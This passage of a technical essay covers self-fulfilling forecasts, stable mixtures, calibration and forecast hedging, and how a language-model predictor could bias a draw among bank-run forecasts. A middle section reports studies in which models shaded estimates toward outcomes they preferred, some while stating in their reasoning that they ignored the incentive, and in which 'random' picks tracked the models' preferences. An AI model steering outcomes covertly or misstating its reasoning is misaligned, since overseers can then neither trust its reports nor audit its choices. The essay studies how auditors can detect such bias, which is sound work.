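The result depends on how strongly people react. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the outcome distribution, β a bound on how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and γ the minimum curvature of the loss. Researchers summarize them in one number,

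ρ = Lβ/γ.

For squared error on a yes-or-no question, ρ is the Lipschitz constant of f. If ρ is below 1, repeated re-forecasting converges. If ρ is exactly 1, it may cycle. For example, with f(p) = 1 − p, a newspaper that starts at 0.3 prints 0.7, then 0.3 again, and never reaches the correct forecast of 0.5. Other algorithms still find a stable point quickly.

Just above 1, the problem becomes hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness for an error tolerance ε even if ρ is at most about 1 + ε/0.0147, which is 1.07 for a tolerance of 0.001. Squared error and a linear response are enough. One of their constructions starts with any map T whose fixed points are hard to find and defines the reaction function

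g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x),

with a small λ. The two maps have the same fixed points, but g makes nearly every forecast come nearly true. It resembles the slight pull towards a chosen forecast in the earlier examples, except that here nobody knows where the pull leads. A forecaster who can learn only by releasing a model and seeing what retraining would produce may need a number of trials that is exponential in the number of dimensions.

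These are worst cases, and linked bank runs may not be among them. If raising one forecast never lowers the probability of any run, re-forecasting from the lowest values finds a solution in a manageable number of rounds, as described earlier. The problem can therefore be hard only if raising some forecast lowers the probability of some run.

### Replacing a mixture with a single forecast

Releasing a new model can cost far more than collecting data, so a method that needs thousands of releases may be impractical. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) gives a method that needs fewer releases and a condition under which one model can replace the mixture.

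Farina and Perdomo first prove that stable mixtures exist by imagining a game between the forecaster and a critic. The forecaster chooses a mixture, and the critic tries to name an alternative that would have predicted the outcomes better. If the critic goes first, the forecaster can release the alternative the critic named, which leaves the critic no advantage. For convex losses, a minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do almost as well by going first. The guarantee cannot be made exact, because in some cases, including the third bank, no mixture is exactly stable. It also requires convexity, since Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short by at least 1/4.

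The method uses each release to rule out part of the remaining range of models, then computes weights for the models it has tried. For a model with d parameters, the number of releases grows roughly as d log(1/ε), and no method can do much better when high accuracy is needed. With a single forecast, it works much like repeated halving. For the third bank, the newspaper prints 0.5 and no run follows. It then prints 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and a run follows each time. After ten banks it can use an equal mix of 0.5 and 0.499, which is stable to within about 0.0005.

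The replacement result needs a stricter condition, which the paper calls EVI-stability after "expected variational inequality". With half the squared error as the loss, a mixture is α-EVI-stable if the average of

(p − f(p))(p − r)

is at most α for every r between 0 and 1. If a mixture meets this condition and ρ is at most 1, its mean is itself a stable forecast to within α. If ρ is above 1, the guarantee has an extra error term that grows with the spread of the mixture.

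The first bank's three candidates show why the limit on ρ matters. Any draw among them is exactly EVI-stable because p − f(p) is zero at each one. But the slope of f reaches 1.245, so the theorem does not apply, and the mean of 0.533 is false.

For the second bank, whose self-fulfilling forecasts run from 0.01 to 0.5, the slope never exceeds 1 and the theorem does apply. The newspaper could print 0.255 every time instead of drawing uniformly from that interval, and the overall probability of a run would still be 0.255. Choosing whether to draw uniformly on the probability, arcsine or log-odds scale then amounts to choosing a single forecast of 0.255, 0.208 or 0.149, respectively.

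When ρ is at most 1, there cannot be separate self-fulfilling forecasts like those of the first bank. A function whose slope never exceeds 1 must follow the diagonal between any two self-fulfilling forecasts, so every forecast between them is also self-fulfilling. The result therefore covers a single self-fulfilling forecast or an unbroken range of them, but not the isolated ones for which people first proposed choosing at random.

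### How much choice a mixture leaves

Stability barely limits which outcome a predictor can bring about. Any weights on the first bank's three candidates give a stable mixture, so the probability of a run can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Exact draws limit the predictor's choice only if somebody else sets the weights, which the definition of stability doesn't require.

The definition also permits some steering that an exact draw rules out. Under squared error, variation in the true probabilities counts in the mixture's favour, and a predictor can use this to offset the error in false forecasts. Suppose it gives its best-scoring false forecast, 0.973, for 99 banks out of 100 and the correct forecast of 0.1 for the other one. The squared gap between forecast and true probability averages about 0.0013, which is less than the variance of the true probabilities, about 0.0069, so the mixture is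 stable. The overall probability of a run is about 0.929, higher than any self-fulfilling forecast would produce. EVI-stability excludes this mixture but accepts every weighting of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

Taking the mixture from an online algorithm keeps the predictor from setting the weights directly. In the first bank example, however, a newspaper that always printed the share of earlier banks with runs would eventually settle near 0.1 or near 0.9, depending largely on how the first few banks fared. A mixture over its forecasts would then put most of its weight near one of those two values. This amounts to one random draw for the whole series, and anyone who could choose or influence the first cases could bias that draw.

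The theorems address a different problem, so none of this counts against them. Farina and Perdomo want to stop developers from endlessly retraining models on data that earlier models have changed. For that purpose, it is enough that no single replacement would have predicted the pooled data better.

### Correlated and sunspot equilibria

Game theorists have long studied random signals that coordinate people. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a device picks a combination of actions at random and shows each player only their own action. No player gains by choosing a different action if the others follow theirs.

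Private signals can produce outcomes that a public announcement cannot. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. Each gets 6 if both yield, and nothing if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. A public coin toss that decides who goes gives each driver 4.5 on average. A device could instead choose with equal probability among "both yield", "only the first goes" and "only the second goes", and tell each driver privately what to do. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go, so yielding is worth 4 on average and going only 3.5. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. A newspaper can't send private signals like these, because everyone reads the same forecast.

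The sunspots described earlier are public signals. In the simplest kind of sunspot equilibrium, each outcome of the signal leads people to a different equilibrium of the underlying game. For example, the two depositors might both withdraw if a coin lands heads and both wait if it lands tails. Neither gains by doing otherwise, because both withdrawing and both waiting are equilibria even without the coin.

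An exact draw among self-fulfilling forecasts has the same structure. Once the newspaper has printed 0.1 or 0.9, people's behaviour is consistent with that figure, so nobody needs to average over the figures it might have printed instead. The main difference is that a coin has no meaning of its own, so the depositors could swap the roles of heads and tails without changing anything. They cannot treat 0.1 as the signal for a probable run without making the forecast false. Somebody also has to decide how often the newspaper will print 0.9, whereas nobody chooses how often sunspots occur.

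A stable mixture is closer to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players compare obeying the device only with committing to one fixed action before they see its signal. Farina and Perdomo likewise compare the mixture with one fixed model for all cases. When several forecasters learn at once, the result is a joint distribution over their models, which may be correlated because the forecasters share a history. But the public reads a forecast after the draw. Anyone who sees 0.49 for the third bank and knows the central bank's rule can tell that a run is certain and the forecast is false.

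## Randomized calibrated forecasting and forecast hedging

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can keep a good long-run record whatever events occur if allowed to randomize, but not otherwise. Their result looks like a precedent for drawing among self-fulfilling forecasts because both methods choose the announced probability at random. They solve different problems, however, because every selection measure over self-fulfilling forecasts already achieves a good long-run record.

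### The calibration score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. Among the days with a forecast of 0.3, for example, it should rain on about 30 per cent. Let n(x) be the number of days, out of the first t, on which the forecaster announced x, and let a(x) be the share of those days on which the event happened. The calibration score is

K = sum over all x of (n(x)/t) × |a(x) − x|,

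so 0 is a perfect score.

The score treats two forecasts as separate even if they differ only slightly. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) describes a forecaster who announces a 30.01 per cent chance of rain on 200 days, 10 of them rainy, and 29.99 per cent on 100 days, 80 of them rainy. The forecaster's score is a very poor 0.33. If the two figures counted as one forecast, the score would be almost perfect, since it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30 per cent.

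A forecaster can also have a good calibration score without skill. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100 per cent chance of rain on rainy days and 0 per cent on dry days, while the other forecasts 50 per cent every day. Both have a calibration score of 0, but their Brier scores, or average squared errors, differ. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Refinement measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast, and it is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. For the first bank, refinement is 0.24 if the newspaper always prints 0.6, and 0.09 if it always prints 0.1 or always prints 0.9, so the forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 are still tied.

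### Why a calibrated forecaster has to randomize

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that forecasters whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. Their certainty doesn't guarantee calibration, because their beliefs may be wrong. Dawid doubted that any forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of events, but he did not rule it out.

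Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated for every sequence of outcomes. If the method is deterministic, the past record fixes the next forecast, x. An opponent, usually called Nature, can work out x in advance and make it rain with probability f(x), where f is a function such that f(x) never equals x. On the days with forecast x, the frequency of rain then approaches f(x) instead of x, so the method is not calibrated.

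Dawid gave a simpler version, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Every forecast then misses by at least 0.5, so K is always at least 0.5. The third bank reacts to forecasts the same way, because the central bank lends only if the published risk is at least 0.5.

Foster and Vohra's forecaster succeeds because Nature must fix each outcome before learning which forecast was randomly selected. Nature may still know the forecaster's method, the whole record and the probabilities of the day's possible forecasts. Under these rules, for any ε > 0, some randomized method has an expected calibration score that is eventually no more than about ε, whatever Nature does.

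### How forecast hedging works

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a method for yes-or-no events that is simple enough to carry out by hand. The forecaster announces only figures on an evenly spaced grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps a running gap for each:

G(x) = (times the event happened after forecast x) − x × (times the forecaster announced x).

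For example, if runs followed 5 of 10 forecasts of 0.3, the gap at 0.3 is 5 − 3 = +2, so that forecast has been too low. If runs followed 3 of 10 forecasts of 0.4, the gap at 0.4 is 3 − 4 = −1, so that forecast has been too high.

The forecaster tries to keep the sum of the squared gaps small. Announcing c changes only the gap at c, which moves by a − c, where a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The sum of squares therefore changes by

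2G(c)(a − c) + (a − c)².

The last term is at most 1 a day, so it adds at most t over t days. That is too little to matter, because the sum of squares for a badly calibrated record grows like t². Calibration therefore depends on the product G(c)(a − c), which the forecaster wants to be zero or negative on average for both possible outcomes.

If some gap is exactly zero, the forecaster announces that figure and the product is zero. Otherwise, the gap at 0 must be positive, since a forecast of 0 can only be too low, and the gap at 1 must be negative. So there must be two adjacent figures where the lower has a positive gap and the higher has a negative one. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with weights that make the average gap zero. For example, if the gaps are +2 at 0.3 and −1 at 0.4, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, because (1/3)(2) + (2/3)(−1) = 0.

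| Forecast | Gap | Weight | Product if the run happens | Product if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +2 | 1/3 | 2 × 0.7 = +1.4 | 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 2/3 | −1 × 0.6 = −0.6 | −1 × (−0.4) = +0.4 |
| Weighted average | 0 | | +0.067 | +0.067 |

The average is the same for both outcomes, so Nature gains nothing by choosing between them. The remaining 0.067 comes from the distance between the two figures, and a finer grid reduces it. Foster and Hart's final version uses the average error at each figure in place of the gap. On a grid with steps of 1/N, its expected long-run calibration score is at most 1/(2N), or 0.05 for a grid in tenths. No method on the same grid can guarantee a lower score, because the event might have a constant probability of 1/(2N), halfway between the two lowest forecasts.

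The weights in this procedure depend only on past errors, and the events need not be related, so Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name for it.

### Minimax procedures, fixed-point procedures and leaked forecasts

With more than two outcomes, there are two general ways to hedge. The stochastic way treats each day as a game in which the forecaster picks a grid forecast, Nature picks an outcome, and the forecaster's loss is whatever these choices add to past errors. If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature was using, the nearest grid forecast would keep the loss small. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some random mixture of forecasts does as well without that knowledge, and linear programming can find it.

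Deterministic forecast hedging requires a milder standard, which Foster and Hart call continuous calibration. Each forecast counts partly towards several overlapping bins, in shares that change gradually with the forecast. For example, a forecast of 0.33 might count 70 per cent towards a bin centred on 0.3 and 30 per cent towards one centred on 0.4. The average error must go to zero under every such system of bins. Forecasts of 0.3001 and 0.2999 count towards the bins in nearly the same shares, and the combined past error changes continuously with the forecast. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is a single forecast that hedges with certainty.

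Defensive forecasting, a rule Vovk, Takemura and Shafer published in 2005, chooses a forecast for a yes-or-no event with only a short search. Perdomo and Recht describe the procedure in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025). For a possible forecast p, the forecaster adds up past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving most weight to errors from forecasts near p, and calls the total S(p). If S(1) is zero or more, the forecast is 1. If S(0) is zero or less, the forecast is 0. Otherwise S changes sign between 0 and 1, and the forecaster repeatedly halves the interval to find a p where S(p) is zero and uses that p as the forecast.

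| | Minimax procedures | Fixed-point procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Today's forecast | drawn at random | determined by the past record |
| Standard achieved | calibration, up to a small error | continuous calibration |
| If Nature sees the forecast first | the guarantee fails | the guarantee holds |
| Computation | linear programming | in general about as hard as finding approximate Nash equilibria |
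| When players respond to such forecasts | average play approaches the correlated equilibria | play is close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds |

Foster and Vohra (1997) established the link to correlated equilibria. Neither kind of procedure determines which equilibrium the players reach if there are several.

The third row matters most for public forecasts. A forecast leaks if whoever controls the outcome can learn it before acting. Deterministic forecasts always leak, since anyone can compute them from the record, so any deterministic procedure that works also works in public. Against the third bank, a newspaper can alternate between 50.01 and 49.99 per cent and have a nearly perfect pooled record, as with the earlier coin toss between 0.49 and 0.51. *Defensive forecasting* notes that the forecasts from its own rule tend to 0.5 against Dawid's version of Nature. In all these cases,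 each forecast still misses the outcome by about 0.5.

If the reaction function f is continuous, a leaked forecast can do better. Foster and Hart (2018) show that the forecasts of a smoothly calibrated procedure must then be near fixed points of f most of the time. Whenever the forecast is close to some c, the event happens with a frequency close to f(c), so the forecasts can be calibrated only if f(c) is close to c. A newspaper could therefore find a self-fulfilling forecast for the first bank without estimating f, by publishing smoothly calibrated forecasts for a long series of identical banks.

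It would not control which of the three it found, and the theorem does not determine this either. Under the simple hedging rule, the choice between pairs of neighbouring forecasts can determine it. Suppose the newspaper prints only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and already has long records for all five. For the first bank's depositors, the average errors are about +0.081, −0.051, −0.024, +0.022 and −0.054. A positive error is followed by a negative one in two places, between 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1. Foster and Hart take the lowest such pair "for concreteness", and note that others would also work. The probability of a run is about 0.15 with the lower pair and about 0.82 with the upper pair. As the grid becomes finer, these probabilities approach 0.1 and 0.9. The choice of pair makes no difference in ordinary forecasting, but here it would determine whether most of the banks fail.

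### How hedging differs from a random draw

Hedging protects the forecaster from an opponent who wants the forecasts to fail. Depositors who react to a forecast printed in a newspaper aren't trying to make it fail, and if the forecast is self-fulfilling, their reaction makes it correct, so there is no error to hedge. The random draw is instead a way to choose among several forecasts that would each be correct if published, a choice Foster and Vohra's forecaster never has.

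Another difference is that hedging requires the forecaster's draw to stay secret until Nature acts, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast has to be seen. In the hedging example, if Nature saw the coin land before acting, it would cause a run after 0.3 and prevent one after 0.4, raising the average product from 0.067 to (1/3)(1.4) + (2/3)(0.4) = 0.73. If the newspaper drew a self-fulfilling forecast of 0.9 but didn't publish it, the probability of a run would be 0.3, the baseline for depositors who ignore the forecast, and the 0.9 would be false.

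Hedging also involves much less randomness than a draw. For yes-or-no events, the forecaster randomizes between neighbouring figures on a grid, so with a fine grid readers would hardly notice which one was picked. Minimax procedures for several outcomes may mix forecasts that are far apart, but Foster and Hart use a fixed-point argument to show that mixing nearby forecasts is always enough. A draw for the first bank may be between 0.1 and 0.9, and mixing figures near 0.5 cannot replace it because none of those figures is self-fulfilling.

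Finally, the two methods differ in who sets the probabilities. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) describes a game in which a separate player, the Random Number Generator, picks the forecast. This resembles a draw with an independent device, except that the forecaster supplies the probabilities and changes them from day to day as errors accumulate. If a draw is meant to keep the predictor's preferences out, the predictor must not set or change the probabilities.

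Recent work on public forecasts mostly keeps the older assumption about what the outcome may depend on. In the model of *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026), many people act on one published forecast, and today's state of the world may depend on all earlier forecasts and outcomes but not on today's actions. This suits a weather forecast that people use to decide whether to carry umbrellas, but not a forecast of a bank run, because the run consists of the readers' own withdrawals.

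### Calibration when the forecast changes the outcome

Perdomo's randomized predictors, described earlier, pass their tests even if a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. To build one, the forecaster runs an online procedure, such as defensive forecasting, for n rounds, which produces n forecasting rules. The forecaster then picks one of these rules at random for each new case, as with a stable mixture. The average error on each test shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This kind of randomization still works after publication, but it spreads the forecasts only as widely as the online procedure did.

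A forecast can pass the tests without being useful, as the earlier example with f(p) = p showed. Perdomo shows the same with a discontinuous example, in which the event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Choosing with equal probability between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test to within any desired margin, but its squared error is about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that this is close to the work of Oesterheld and colleagues on the scores of self-fulfilling forecasts.

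One repair is to forecast something the announcement does not affect. For the third bank, the chance of a run is 0 if the central bank lends and 1 if it does not, and both conditional forecasts stay true whatever the newspaper prints. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that correct forecasts exist again if they are conditional on observed facts that separate the forecast from the outcome. It also proves that the usual proper scoring rules generally still fail to elicit them. For the first bank, the separating fact would be how many depositors withdraw, and knowing that nearly answers the original question.

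Achieving calibration is also much easier than learning where repeated forecasting will settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study prediction sets, which are lists of outcomes meant to include the true one with, say, 90 per cent probability, even after retraining has settled. If the reaction may have a Lipschitz constant L of 1 or more, no procedure with finite data can guarantee this coverage for all such reactions without sometimes listing every possible outcome. If L is below 1, the data needed grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.9 requires a hundred times as much data as L = 0.

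Their proof uses small upward and downward shifts, like those that each reduced the second bank's interval to one of its ends. If the event is always more likely than the forecast by ε, re-forecasting ends near 1, and if it is always less likely by ε, re-forecasting ends near 0. With ε = 0.001, telling these two worlds apart at a forecast of 0.5 takes about 250,000 cases at two standard errors. Separate self-fulfilling forecasts can exist only if L is above 1, where this general guarantee is unavailable, so a newspaper that needs to draw among such forecasts can never rely on it. The theorem concerns the worst reaction functions of a given strength, so the first bank's candidates may be much easier to estimate.

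### Every selection measure is calibrated

Suppose the newspaper covers a long series of separate banks, all like the first. For bank t it prints a forecast p_t, chosen in any way from 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The outcome y_t is 1 if a run follows and 0 if not. Because the printed forecast is self-fulfilling, the probability of a run is f(p_t) = p_t. The expected value of y_t − p_t, given the past record and the printed forecast, is therefore zero.

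For each candidate p, the error a(p) − p is an average over the n(p) banks for which the newspaper printed p. The terms in this average are bounded, and each has an expected value of zero given everything before it. If n(p) grows without limit, the average goes to zero by the law of large numbers. If n(p) stops growing, the weight n(p)/t goes to zero. In both cases (n(p)/t) × |a(p) − p| goes to zero, and so does K, which is the sum of three such terms.

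The argument does not depend on the selection measure. The newspaper may draw with equal weights, let the predictor choose according to its preferences, or print 0.9 every time and see about 90 per cent of the banks suffer runs. In each case its record will be calibrated in the long run with probability one, so a calibrated record is no evidence that the draw was fair.

Stricter versions of the test do not help. Dawid's 1982 theorem lets an auditor pick any subset of cases, as long as the decision to include each case uses only information available before its outcome. The auditor might look only at banks that followed a run, or only at those that received the predictor's preferred forecast. In each infinite subset, the frequency of runs still approaches the average forecast. Changing the scoring rule does not help either, because Foster and Hart prove in *Proper Calibeating* (2026) that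 a calibrated procedure is calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule.

Standard accuracy guarantees have the same limitation. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm whose Brier score competes with that of the best combination of a given set of simple predictors, against an opponent who adapts to the record. As in the definition of a stable mixture, the comparison uses the outcomes that actually occurred, so a newspaper that always printed 0.9 would do as well as any constant forecast.

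The proof needs one adjustment if the self-fulfilling forecasts form a continuum. When the second bank's newspaper draws from the interval between 0.01 and 0.5, it almost never prints the same figure twice, so each forecast forms a group of one. The calibration score under a plain uniform draw then stays near 0.34 even though every forecast is correct. Dawid avoids this by grouping all forecasts within a small distance δ of some value. With such groups, or with the overlapping bins of continuous calibration, uniform draws on the probability, arcsine and log-odds scales all pass the calibration test.

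*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) shows that two forecasters who both pass a strong calibration test on the same sequence of outcomes must agree in the long run, so the forecasts they agree on can count as the objective probabilities. Self-fulfilling forecasters need not agree, because their different forecasts produce different outcomes. A newspaper that always prints 0.1 and one that always prints 0.9, each about its own banks, can both pass forever without their forecasts converging. If the second newspaper instead made private forecasts about the first one's banks, which could not affect them, it would soon fail.

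Over a finite record, a newspaper that draws its forecasts fairly can get a worse calibration score than one that always prints the same forecast. After 1,000 banks, a newspaper that always prints 0.9 has an expected calibration score of about 0.008, all of it from sampling error. One that draws equally from the three candidates has an expected score of about 0.016, because each forecast is tested on only about a third as many banks and outcomes vary more after a forecast of 0.6. An editor comparing calibration scores would usually prefer the newspaper that always prints 0.9.

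## How a model could bias the draw, and how that can be checked

A calibrated record is no evidence that a draw was fair, so auditors have to look at how the newspaper carried it out. A draw has five steps: estimating f, listing the self-fulfilling forecasts, setting the tolerance and the weights, obtaining a random number, and announcing the result. A language model could do all five by itself, and its preferences or errors could affect the outcome at each step.

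### What each step leaves open

Estimating f takes judgement, because it means predicting how depositors would react to figures that nobody has printed. Listing the candidates also takes judgement about where to search and when to stop. In the earlier examples, changing the tolerance and the weights moved the probability of a run between 0.42 and 0.68, and anyone who sets them after seeing the list knows which way they will move it. A model that makes up its own random number can choose it to get a particular forecast, and even a number from outside needs a rule that assigns numbers to forecasts. Finally, f describes the reaction to one announcement, and the same figure under a more alarming headline would have a different f.

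A model can bias the draw through its estimates just as easily as through the random number. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for quantities that are hard to verify, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold in one version, or if it was not in the other. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would favour the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favoured it about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58 per cent of the time. The Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet.

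An estimate of f is also a number that is hard to verify and has consequences. But the giraffe questions are artificial, and these models had not been given the kind of training that Bengio and colleagues propose for a Predictor. The result shows that consequences can influence numerical estimates, but not how large the effect would be in a system designed to prevent it.

### A fair draw from an incomplete list

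Leaving 0.1 off the first bank's list raises the probability of a run from 0.533 to 0.75, even if the draw between 0.6 and 0.9 is fair. Across a hundred unrelated banks, that means about 75 runs instead of 53.

If f is continuous, a simple check would catch this omission. The slope of f at 0.6 is 1.225, so f lies below the diagonal just to the left of 0.6. It cannot lie below the diagonal at 0, because probabilities are never negative, so there must be another fixed point below 0.6. In general, if f crosses the diagonal at every fixed point instead of only touching it, then it crosses from above at the lowest and highest ones. A list of candidates that starts or ends with a point where f crosses from below is therefore incomplete.

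The check fails if two neighbouring candidates are missing. The forecast 0.9 makes a consistent list by itself, and the probability of a run is then 0.9. For separate code to miss both 0.1 and 0.6, the estimate of f has to be wrong, and the size of the necessary error follows from the gap between f(p) and p:

| Announcement p | f(p) − p |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.081 |
| 0.3 | −0.054 |
| 0.77 | +0.022 |
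| 1 | −0.054 |

The sign changes three times, so f has at least three fixed points. A continuous estimate within 0.02 of the truth at these four announcements must also have at least three, though they may be in slightly different places. An estimate that is 0.06 too high everywhere below 0.7 has no fixed point near 0.1 or 0.6. One that is 0.03 too low everywhere above 0.5 has none near 0.6 or 0.9.

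### Why errors in f are hard to catch

An outcome tests only the forecast that the newspaper announced. If 0.1 is missing from the list, the newspaper never prints it, so we couldn't learn what would happen if it did, even by observing a thousand more banks.

The opposite mistake, including a false candidate, eventually shows up in the record. If the list wrongly includes 0.3, the newspaper will sometimes print 0.3, and runs will follow 24.6 per cent of the time. About 250 such cases are enough to distinguish 24.6 per cent from 30 per cent at two standard errors. This is a reason to include a candidate when estimators disagree about it, since the record won't reveal a candidate that was wrongly left out. The drawbacks are that the newspaper will print some false forecasts in the meantime and that any single estimator can add an entry to the list.

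The newspaper could also test f directly by printing figures it does not believe to be self-fulfilling. To confirm the signs in the table at two standard errors, it would need about 250 banks for the announcement 0.3 and about 1,340 for 0.77, all with the same reaction function. It would also have to publish forecasts it expected to be wrong by about five and two percentage points, respectively.

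Bengio and colleagues suggest getting data more easily by creating toy situations in which a prediction affects the outcome and adding the results to the training set. This would train a network to estimate reactions, but its estimates might still be wrong for real depositors. Its estimates for announcements that nobody makes can never be checked against the record.

### How well language models choose at random

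The simplest way to hold a draw would be to give a model the list and ask it to pick one forecast at random. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, models mostly did badly on tasks like this.

In the largest of these tests, reported in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions. When a model produced all 1,000 numbers in one response, the median model passed a statistical test on only 7 per cent of the distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. The separate requests are the better guide to a public draw, since a newspaper needs one forecast at a time. Zhao, Du and Wang also asked for multiple-choice questions with the correct answer placed at random among four positions. GPT-OSS-120B put it in position C 54.6 per cent of the time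 and in position A 4.5 per cent.

A model can understand the request and still fail to draw at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right probabilities. In another test, which closely resembles a draw between the bank's two stable forecasts, the model was supposed to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time, but it answered 1 every time. A newspaper that relied on such a draw would print the same forecast for every bank.

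Changing how the software picks words from the model's probabilities helps little, because the probabilities themselves are wrong. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Training aimed at this problem reduced the figure to 0.041, still about eight times the correct value. On types of distribution not in the training data, the training removed 36 per cent of the error, compared with 19 per cent for the best method without training.

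Other attempted remedies have the model produce its own randomness in an intermediate step. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the random strings models write favour some characters over others, so it has the model compare two strings rather than rely on one. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) has the model accept or reject proposed coin flips so that the accepted ones come closer to the right frequencies. It also warns that hidden bias could make random tie-breakers unfair, and choosing among equally correct forecasts is such a tie-break.

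Models draw at random much better when they are given a random number. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, gave models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to turn it into a draw from a stated distribution. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for a uniformly random digit. The hard part is therefore generating the random number, which a newspaper can do without a language model. It can then use the number to pick one of three forecasts with one line of code.

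### Telling lack of skill from a preference

A model that picks 0.9 too often may be biased towards bank runs, the numeral 0.9, or the last item on a list. Gu and colleagues found that such biases can depend on the order of the options. When they asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the model mostly chose "up". After they moved "up" and "down" to the front, it mostly chose "left" and "right".

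An auditor could separate these explanations by changing the presentation while keeping the outcomes the same. If the auditor shuffles the list with an outside device, a bias towards certain positions no longer favours any particular forecast. Asking about the bank's survival instead of a run turns the candidates 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. A model biased towards the numeral 0.9 will choose it in both versions, while one biased towards runs will choose 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

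Betley and colleagues tested whether models' preferences show up in choices that are meant to be random. They had models score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, and then, in a new conversation, pick "completely at random" between two of them for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model chose it was 0.82. An inability to choose randomly unaided could explain part of this, so they also gave the model tools. With a clock that showed the time to the microsecond, the correlation was still 0.53, although the model checked the clock every time. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

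The clock was random enough, but the model often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it. A coin leaves less room for interpretation because it has an obvious rule, heads for the first option and tails for the second. This is good evidence that lack of skill was not the only cause of the bias. Betley and colleagues could not rule out that the model was choosing what it thought best for the friends, since its scores for that were similar to its preference scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did not show the bias at their highest reasoning setting.

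Practice can improve a model's sampling, and shuffling the list removes the effect of habitually favoring certain positions, but neither removes a preference between outcomes. A preference also pushes many draws in the same direction, whereas the effect of a habit depends on how someone happened to order each list. Either a habit or a preference can decide a single draw, such as which forecast the newspaper prints about one bank on one morning.

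### Bias that nobody intended

Ordinary training can produce a skewed draw without rewarding any particular outcome. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that many models keep giving similar "random" numbers even at settings that encourage variety, and suggested that the training data is partly responsible. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 per cent of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent of requests.

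The later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and give good answers, seem to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match with the target distribution and 1 for no overlap. For the OLMo 2 model, the distance was 0.236 after initial training and rose at each of three later stages, to 0.442. Another model, Qwen2.5, did not show this effect after further training on computer code. Gu and colleagues found a similar difference in OLMo 3. When asked for a random digit, the fully trained version gave 3 a probability of 69 per cent, while the version before instruction training gave no digit more than 14 per cent.

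Approximation can also distort the list of candidates. Statisticians often pull uncertain estimates towards an average because this tends to reduce the typical error. Suppose the predictor pulls its estimates of f 5 per cent of the way towards 0.3. This changes no estimate by more than about three percentage points, but it removes 0.6 and 0.9 from the list, just as readers' slight distrust of the forecast did. The newspaper would always print about 12 per cent, and the probability of a run would be about 11 per cent. Pulling the estimates 11 per cent of the way towards 0.8 instead would leave only the upper candidate. The average in the training data would then determine which outcome the bank faced, although nobody had chosen that average for this purpose.

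### Random numbers from outside

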